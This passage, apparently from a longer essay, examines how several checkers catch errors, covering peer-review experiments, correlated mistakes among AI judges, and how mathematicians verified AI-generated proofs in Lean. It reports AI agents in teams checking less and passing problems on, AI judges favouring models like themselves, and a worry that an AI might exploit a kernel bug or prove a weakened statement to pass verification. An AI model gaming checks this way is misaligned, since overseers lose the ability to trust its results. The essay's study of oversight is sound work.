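People could also insist on designs that stay safe despite several mistakes, just as a stable argument holds up despite several mistakes. JATR's chair, Christopher Hart, similarly called for fail-safe designs that rely less on pilots to prevent disaster. If two independent sensors each give a false reading on 1 flight in 10,000, a system that acts only when both agree would face two false readings on about 1 flight in 100 million. Such margins add cost and weight, and people would sometimes have to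 turn down a better design because its safety depended on too many things going exactly right.

The people checking the connections between parts also need time. Certifying the 737 MAX took almost five years, and the documents still fell behind the design. An AI might revise a design many times in a day, and changing one of 1,000 parts could affect its connection with any of the other 999. Unless people can freeze a version while they check it, they may approve a design that the AI has already replaced.

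## Whether many checkers catch what one would miss

A specialist checking one part of a plan will miss some flaws, so an institution may ask several people to check the same part. How much this helps depends on how many flaws each person finds and whether they all miss the same ones.

### How many errors reviewers find

To test peer reviewers, Fiona Godlee of the medical journal *BMJ* and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that 221 replied. They found a median of two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The full results, which Godlee and colleagues published in 1998, showed that neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports changed how many errors they found.

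A larger experiment gave similar results. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) recruited 607 *BMJ* reviewers and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or about 30%. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but more than 60% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejecting the paper missed it.

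Training some of the reviewers made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. The experiments may understate what reviewers notice, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third, but that cannot explain why some reviewers found none.

### When two committees judge the same papers

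NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether a second group of reviewers would reach the same decision as the first. In 2014 its organisers chose about 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

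The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. If both had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Again, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

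Much of this disagreement was about taste. After correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer. When the 2021 organisers asked committee members about the papers on which the committees had disagreed, 48% of the replies described the paper as borderline. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal.

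Cortes and Lawrence point out that agreement would not have shown that the committees were right. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. It may even be better for reviewers to make different mistakes, so that they do not always reject the same kind of paper.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose five reviewers each find 30% of the errors in a paper, roughly as Schroter's reviewers did, and each finds errors independently of the others. The chance that all five miss a given error is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so together they would find about 83% of the errors.

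Now suppose that 40% of the errors lie in a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because none of them knows much statistics. Each still finds 30% of all the errors, which is half of the 60% they can see. Together they find 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 58%. Counting the errors each reviewer finds would not distinguish these five from the first five.

Adding a sixth reviewer with the same blind spot raises the share of errors found only to 59%, and even a thousand such reviewers could not find more than 60%. But a sixth reviewer who finds 30% of every kind of error, including the statistical ones, raises the share to about 71%.

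A shared blind spot also makes it hard to tell how many errors remain. Reviewers can normally estimate this by comparing their lists. If a plan contains 100 errors and two independent reviewers find 30 each, about nine errors will be on both lists. The second reviewer has then found about 30% of the first one's errors, which suggests that her 30 are about 30% of the total, so there are about 100. If neither reviewer can see 40 of the errors, and each finds 30 of the other 60, about 15 will be on both lists. By the same reasoning, each seems to have found half of the errors, and the plan seems to contain only 60.

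### The effective number of checkers

Statisticians measure how much independent information a group of checkers provides with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of checkers and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their mistakes. ρ is 0 if one checker's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if all the checkers make mistakes on exactly the same cases.

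The formula for the effective number of checkers comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average varies by chance. The average of *n* independent and equally good judgments has 1/*n* of the variance of a single judgment. A correlation of ρ between judgments multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent checkers whose average would have the same variance.

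| Correlation (ρ) | 3 checkers | 10 checkers | 100 checkers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Any number of checkers is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two. Reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 helps ten checkers far more than hiring another 90 people like them.

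### What makes experts independent

Experts read the same journals and talk to one another, so they are rarely independent in this statistical sense. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén asks only that they be autonomous, which is easier. An autonomous expert does not accept a claim just because another expert does, but may still be persuaded by a colleague's evidence. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and work only from the symptoms and test results. She may privately think the first doctor is probably right, but the patient wants to know what she would have concluded without his diagnosis.

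Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement is better evidence when the experts are more autonomous. Suppose two pairs of doctors each consider 100 possible diagnoses, of which 50 are correct. Every doctor accepts 65 diagnoses, and in each pair, both doctors accept 40 of the correct ones. The doctors in one pair are autonomous, while those in the other defer to each other and so agree more often overall. Their extra agreement must be on incorrect diagnoses. If the autonomous doctors both accept 5 incorrect diagnoses and the deferential doctors both accept 15, a diagnosis that both doctors accept is correct 40 times out of 45 (89%) with the autonomous pair, but only 40 times out of 55 (73%) with the deferential pair.

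Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that this result depends on assuming that both pairs agree on equally many correct diagnoses. It would be just as fair to assume that they agree on equally many incorrect ones, say 5. The deferential pair's extra agreement would then be on correct diagnoses. If those doctors both accepted 45 correct diagnoses, they would be right in 45 of the 50 cases where they agreed (90%), slightly more often than the autonomous pair. Deciding which assumption is realistic requires an account of how deference affects a group's reasoning, not just probability theory.

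Wright's account, *critical triangulation*, holds that a group is less likely to accept a false claim if its members examine it from more of the relevant viewpoints. An expert who simply defers to others withholds her own viewpoint. But ten experts with identical training could each decide alone and still do little more than check the same evidence ten times, so Wright thinks independence also requires different perspectives. For example, a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist are less likely to accept a false claim about unemployment than three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve.

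This seems a better guide for oversight than keeping experts apart. The three train engineers could explain the power failure only after comparing their figures, so isolating them would have made them more independent but less useful. An institution can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by having checkers write down their findings before they discuss them.

### Choosing different methods

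Checkers with different training may still all use the same method. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled how a scientific community should divide its members between rival methods, and found that the community often does better when some members pursue the less promising method.

Suppose ten researchers are looking for a hidden flaw in an AI system. They can test how the system behaves (method A) or examine its internal workings (method B). If *n* researchers use a method, the probability that it finds the flaw is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^n) for method A and 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^n) for method B. Each researcher added to a method helps less than the one before, and the probability of success never exceeds 60% for method A or 40% for method B.

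If all ten researchers use A, they have about a 60% chance of finding the flaw. If five use A and five use B, A has a 58% chance of finding it and B has a 39% chance. If the methods succeed independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (0.42 × 0.61), or about 74%.

But a researcher who only wants to use a method that works should choose A. Someone who left the other nine to try B alone would have a 20% chance of success instead of 60%. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can solve this problem, though it is a less admirable motive than the desire for truth. Suppose the researchers who use a successful method share a prize for it. When all ten use A, each can expect 6% of a prize, but anyone who moved to B alone could expect 20%. On these numbers, researchers would keep moving to B until six used A and four used B, which also gives about a 74% chance of success and is the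 best division.

Copies of an AI model would not compete for credit unless someone designed them to. Ten copies asked to pick the most promising method might well all pick the same one, so whoever assigned the work would have to tell some of them to use a different one.

The benefit also depends on the two methods failing for different reasons. If B could succeed only when A did, splitting the researchers equally would give them a 58% chance, slightly worse than having all ten use A.

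### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models used as checkers can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

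*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. When some models judged other models' answers, they favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

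For oversight, how similar a checker is to the AI it checks may matter even more than how similar the checkers are to each other. The errors left in an AI's plan are mostly ones the AI failed to notice, and a checker that resembles it will tend to miss them too.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which compares 37 models, reports that some of their shared "errors" are answers marked wrong because the test is flawed. But flawed questions cannot easily explain why more accurate models favour answers from models like themselves.

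Researchers have since applied the formula for the effective number of checkers to panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same task would be equivalent to 5.8 independent judges.

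When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The models in that panel were fairly old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

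Mixing strong and weak models helped more. A panel of six leading models was worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker, openly released models raised this to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, because weaker judges make more mistakes. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best. Variety therefore seems to help most when even the best checkers are often wrong.

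### Votes and reasons

A majority vote can reject correct answers that some members of a group gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of legal questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On questions where several models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

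No method of counting the votes could reliably identify the lone model with the right answer. But if that model can cite the relevant statute, a lawyer can look it up. Likewise, if only one of five reviewers notices a mistake in a calculation, that reviewer would lose a vote four to one, but if the reviewer can point to the mistake, the other four can check that line and accept the correction.

This makes disagreement worth investigating, whichever side has more votes, provided that people can verify an error once someone has shown it to them.

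### AI-written reviews and scientific monocultures

Many peer reviewers already have AI write their reviews. In November 2025 *Nature* reported on an analysis of about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews in full.

If each of a paper's four reviewers independently has a 21% chance of submitting an AI-written review, about one paper in five will receive at least two such reviews. If the errors in two favourable AI-written reviews are as strongly correlated as those of Hossain's three leading models, the pair is worth only about 1.3 independent opinions, though an editor may count it as two.

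The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of a wider loss of variety in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They compare science to farming, in which planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole harvest vulnerable to one disease. They describe two kinds of scientific monoculture. In a *monoculture of knowing*, researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI. In a *monoculture of knowers*, they replace people of different backgrounds and viewpoints with AI tools, which they wrongly assume have no viewpoint.

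Messeri and Crockett think scientists in a monoculture may not notice what they are missing. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. The two reviewers with a shared blind spot made a similar mistake when they compared their lists and concluded that the plan contained only 60 errors.

They warn about what could happen to science rather than measure what has happened. The later findings on correlated errors support one part of their argument, the danger of treating several AI tools as independent viewpoints. But people can form monocultures too, as Wright's three macroeconomists show. Adding an AI reviewer to a panel like that might increase its variety, whereas replacing every human reviewer with the same AI would reduce it.

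### When everyone relies on someone else to check

People often do less when they know that others could act, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found the same problem among AI agents. Teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference arose because agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on to others.

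If reviewers look less carefully because others are also checking, this could cancel out the benefit of having more of them. Five independent reviewers who each find 30% of the errors find 83% together. If each finds only 10% because they look less carefully, together they find 41%. If each finds only 7%, the five together do no better than one careful reviewer working alone.

Letting the agents discuss the task in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety did, as did having a coordinator publish the requirements for safe work.

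A named safety lead does not need to do all the checking, but somebody has to know which checks the others have completed and must not take their silence as approval. The Nimrod's independent adviser added a name to the safety case but did not really check it.

### Errors that AI finds and people miss

An AI reviewer can still be valuable despite serious blind spots, as long as they differ from those of the human reviewers. The sixth reviewer, who raised the total from 58% to 71%, was no better than the others at finding errors overall but found errors that they could not.

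There is good evidence that AI finds errors that human reviewers miss. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in peer-reviewed papers published by leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes it reported and confirmed that 263, or 83%, were real. Most were minor, but some might have affected the papers' results.

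AI reviews can also be useful before publication. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in January 2026, gave every paper in the main track a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy. The survey measured people's opinions of the reviews, which are weaker evidence than mistakes that experts have confirmed.

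The human experts in Bianchi's experiment were still needed, because about one in six of the reported mistakes was a false alarm. But checking a specific complaint is usually much quicker than searching a whole paper, so it seems sensible for AI to look for possible errors and for people to decide which ones are real. People should also keep searching for errors themselves, because the 83% figure does not measure how many mistakes the AI missed.

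An institution could repeat Godlee's experiment with human and AI reviewers to estimate how many errors both would miss. If it planted 100 errors in a plan and each group found 60, together they could have found anywhere from 60 to 100, depending on how much their lists overlapped. The institution would learn more from the errors both groups missed than from either group's score. But people can plant only errors they understand, so the test would be least informative about mistakes that no human knows how to recognise.

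## How mathematicians handled proofs that nobody had understood

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often with arguments that no person had read in full. Mathematicians had to decide whether to accept these results before anyone understood them. They relied on proof-checking software for the Riemann hypothesis. Five outside experts judged a result in quantum physics, and OpenAI left hundreds of other papers for anyone to examine.

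The disputes began on 8 September, when OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents found that the equations can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems for about a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, got into a dispute with OpenAI over credit. Twenty-five Fields medalists then warned that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics.

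### What a proof assistant does

Mathematicians write proofs for one another, so they leave out steps that an expert can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic, and a *proof assistant* is software that checks whether each step follows. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's users have built a shared library called Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

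Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been formalising a more modern proof of the theorem, congratulated the company in a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026).

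Every Lean proof has to pass the *kernel*, a small program that makes the final check. Even if the AI that wrote the proof is unreliable or dishonest, a working kernel will reject any step that doesn't follow. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written, so people who rely on the result still need to know what the theorem says.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … . Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

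On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At 50 pages a day, one person would need almost 14 years to read that many pages.

A day later, the people who develop Lean and its library announced that they had full confidence in the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) goes through four criteria that Buzzard had set out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), eight days before the release.

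Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that requires only "natural numbers" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used a statement from Mathlib that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It is only two lines long, and since it came from the shared library, Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof.

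The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files on the day of the release, and dozens of other people have done the same. Compiling takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People checking the Riemann proof did not have to depend on Anthropic for computing power. Michael Rubinstein, for example, used the University of Waterloo's servers, according to his project page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

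A Lean file can compile and still prove something other than what its title says. An author could redefine the zeta function to make the claim trivial, or add the claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file containing only the statement and relying only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code, and the statements matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

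The remaining danger is a bug in the kernel. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try unless asked. To guard against this, Lean's users export the raw proof, in this case a file of about 62 gigabytes, and run it through several checkers written in different programming languages. Those checkers are unlikely to share a bug, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among similar AI judges.

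Breitner had recently created one of these checkers, con-leche. A formal proof, which assumes set theory, shows that con-leche can never accept a proof of a false statement. An older version gave no verdict on the Riemann proof because it could not handle one of the proof's constructions, but the newer version accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to find. The results came from Lean and the other checkers. Claude's involvement would have been a serious weakness if the results had depended on its opinion of the proof. Both mathematicians also published what others need to repeat the checks without Claude.

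People had to understand the two-line statement, the definitions behind it and the programs that checked the proof, but not the proof's 17 million lines. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's description of the result: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### A committee for Yang–Mills theory

In late October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. Physicists have long used the theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had given it a rigorous foundation in four dimensions. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, while the other half, about the mass of the theory's lightest particle, is still open.

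OpenAI recruited outside experts as "shepherds" for this result and two others. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), their job was to understand each proof, verify it, explain it readably, check which earlier work it drew on and decide how to publish it. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force, chaired the five-member Yang–Mills committee.

In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported that they were concentrating on the Lean proof (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). They were checking whether its definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether it corresponded to the written proof, which ran to 1,147 pages (Lausson, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, 2026). Mathematicians were by then pressing the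 reviewing committee to publish the material, which it was withholding until it finished its review.

By 25 November the committee had accepted the proof but had also found two faults that Lean could not have detected. Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. OpenAI had also failed to properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests.

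A theorem can be too weak because something much simpler than the intended object also satisfies it. For example, a theory in which particles never interact is enough to prove that some quantum field theory exists in four dimensions. Lean could certify that proof, but physicists would learn nothing about the strong force from it. Only someone who knows what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from simpler theories would notice the problem.

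The committee took about a month, whereas the Lean community had certified the Riemann proof in a day. The committee's secrecy also kept other people from looking for mistakes. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay before such releases, so that readers receive a proof together with an account of what it establishes, but they accept that the group applying such a policy should not set it. They decided not to delay any more releases until physicists had discussed the question openly, and published the rest of OpenAI's material that day, marked as unassessed.

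### 722 papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, each with "OpenAI" as its author. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. If one specialist needed two weeks to check each paper, checking them all would take almost 28 years.

OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Fewer than half of the 722 papers did, and the code did not always prove what the paper claimed. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main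 theorem.

Five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically applied Buzzard's four tests to the papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect the papers to fail. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and found them internally consistent, but said he had not understood any of them. Dozens of people were checking the Riemann proof within a day because it settled the most famous problem in mathematics. Most of the 722 papers had no such attraction, and nobody was responsible for checking any particular one.

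In September, Trombetti (2026) proposed in *ProofForum* a public website where people would record that they had found a gap in a proof, repaired it, simplified an argument or recognised a result as already known. These records would gradually build up "collective mathematical confidence" in the proof. He had already submitted AI-generated papers in group theory that he had not fully checked, partly to see what other people would find.

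Some enthusiasts wanted to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but think that doing it badly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than just waste resources. They want a large, coordinated effort. Such care mattered for the Riemann proof, because the people certifying it could rely on Mathlib's definition only after experts had checked that definition.

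### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

A website called Left to Solve invites people to use their AI agents on any of 45,232 open problems. On 1 December, news reports credited it with 2,616 solutions. But the computer scientist Richard DeMillo reports in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) that thousands of the submissions software had accepted needed further judgment, and that many had already turned out to address the wrong question.

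Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately created such a proof. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version required only that the sum of two primes minus the even number equal zero. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtracting 20 from 6 gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore passed as an answer for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. When he tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, 3 and 3 was the wrong answer for all but one.

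Anyone who knows Lean well could find the fault in a statement that short, but longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that an AI wrote. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

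He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If one of them described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, which could let in groups that don't belong on the list and leave the theorem weaker but still true.

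A formal proof may also fail to support the written argument that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it may prove the same theorem in a different way. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who trusts the written version because of the Lean certificate may be relying on steps that no person or machine has checked.

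### Making the Riemann proof readable

Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, other people had produced several shorter or more readable versions of his proof, nearly all of them with AI. Rubinstein and McBurnett describe the main ones:

| Version | Who produced it | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | Alpöge and Claude | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Readable Lean edition | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | 300,000 lines | Nothing |
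| Compact Lean edition | The same team | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Written exposition | Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Written account | Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude | 73 pages | Steps that it identifies as taken on trust |

The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original. Shortening an ordinary proof that much would risk introducing mistakes, but anyone could check that this version still proved the same theorems. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, and all accepted it after five hours. Bartosz Naskręcki also built an interactive map of the proof, linked line by line to the Lean code.

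The written versions are harder to judge. Rubinstein's 164-page first draft appeared the day after Alpöge's release, and a 265-page version followed a day later. He calls it a working guide and an aid to studying the proof. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered claims, proves none of them outright, and lists the inputs it takes from the Lean code. A readable text does not mean that anyone understands the proof. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, one of the 25 Fields medallists, calling AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones.

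Axiom has extended Alpöge's method to a more general hypothesis that covers whole families of number systems, though the result so far depends on three published theorems. This suggests that people working with AI can build on a proof well before they can fully explain it.

AGMAI, a group concerned with AI-generated mathematics, had already considered who should do the explaining. It received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results, and in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) it published recommendations that a clear plurality of them supported. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should publish it and give talks about it in the usual way. If nobody does, the company should:

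- search the literature and credit earlier ideas, even those its model rediscovered independently
- produce the most readable version its models can write
- formalise the proof as far as possible
- reveal the prompts and the estimated cost, and say how many comparable problems the models failed to solve

AGMAI also recommends that companies pay for the work of understanding their results but not direct it. Existing nonprofit organisations would decide who received the money, and mathematicians would choose what to study. The Yang–Mills committee's complaint about missing credits shows why the literature search matters. The Riemann proof fitted the recommendations less well, because Anthropic's own employees produced the much shorter Lean versions and outsiders used Anthropic's model to write the explanations. The whole proof was public, so nobody had to ask the company for permission, but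 the company's tools shaped much of what people read about the proof.

### Ninety people and a rival proof

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a different one, 940 pages long, that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil released it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

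About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean, as McBurnett reports. They showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo could not prove that step without already having proved the hypothesis. They also found 293 statements that were false as printed. That number alone does not show that the argument fails, because a long draft may contain many slips that its author could easily repair.

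McBurnett thinks no journal could match the speed and depth of this review. Formalising the manuscript also changed each reviewer's task. A journal referee reading page 400 has to remember what page 30 established and judge whether it is enough to support the argument there. When people write both pages in Lean, the software checks that connection, so each person can work on one part without holding the rest in mind.

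### What else a proof is for

In 1979 DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, discuss it, look for mistakes and use its ideas in their own work. The three thought nobody would do this for the long, tedious formal proofs that researchers hoped to write about computer programs. DeMillo now applies the argument to Lean in Number 10. He recalls NASA's SIFT project of the 1980s, in which enthusiasm for formal verification exceeded what researchers had achieved. An independent review exposed the gaps, and by his account the US defence research agency DARPA stopped funding such work until researchers acknowledged the field's limits.

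The Riemann proof supports part of DeMillo's view. Mathematicians accepted it through a very social process, comparing results, writing new files and arguing about which checks were enough. But they scrutinized the statement and the checkers instead of the argument, and that was enough to establish that the theorem is true.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have justified mathematical beliefs because people can grasp them and share their ideas. Someone who follows a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result, whereas most people who believe a theorem because the proof checker Lean accepted it are relying on testimony. They acknowledge that mathematicians already trust colleagues for tools from outside their own fields, but say that a person can in principle check an ordinary proof alone.

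That difference is smaller than it appears. Few mathematicians have ever checked a long modern proof together with everything it cites, so most have always accepted such proofs on authority. And someone with a large enough computer can run con-leche on the Riemann proof in minutes, verifying the result without understanding it.

Friedman accepts theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He describes a proof as a dialogue between someone making a claim and a sceptic who resists it, and says that Lean automates the sceptic's part. When people play that part themselves, they also test their own mental pictures. For example, someone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle in three places soon sees why it can cross no more than twice. People who only receive a certificate don't get this practice. Friedman's case for human scepticism in Proofs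 and Prompts therefore rests partly on its benefit to the sceptic, which would remain even if Lean never made a mistake.

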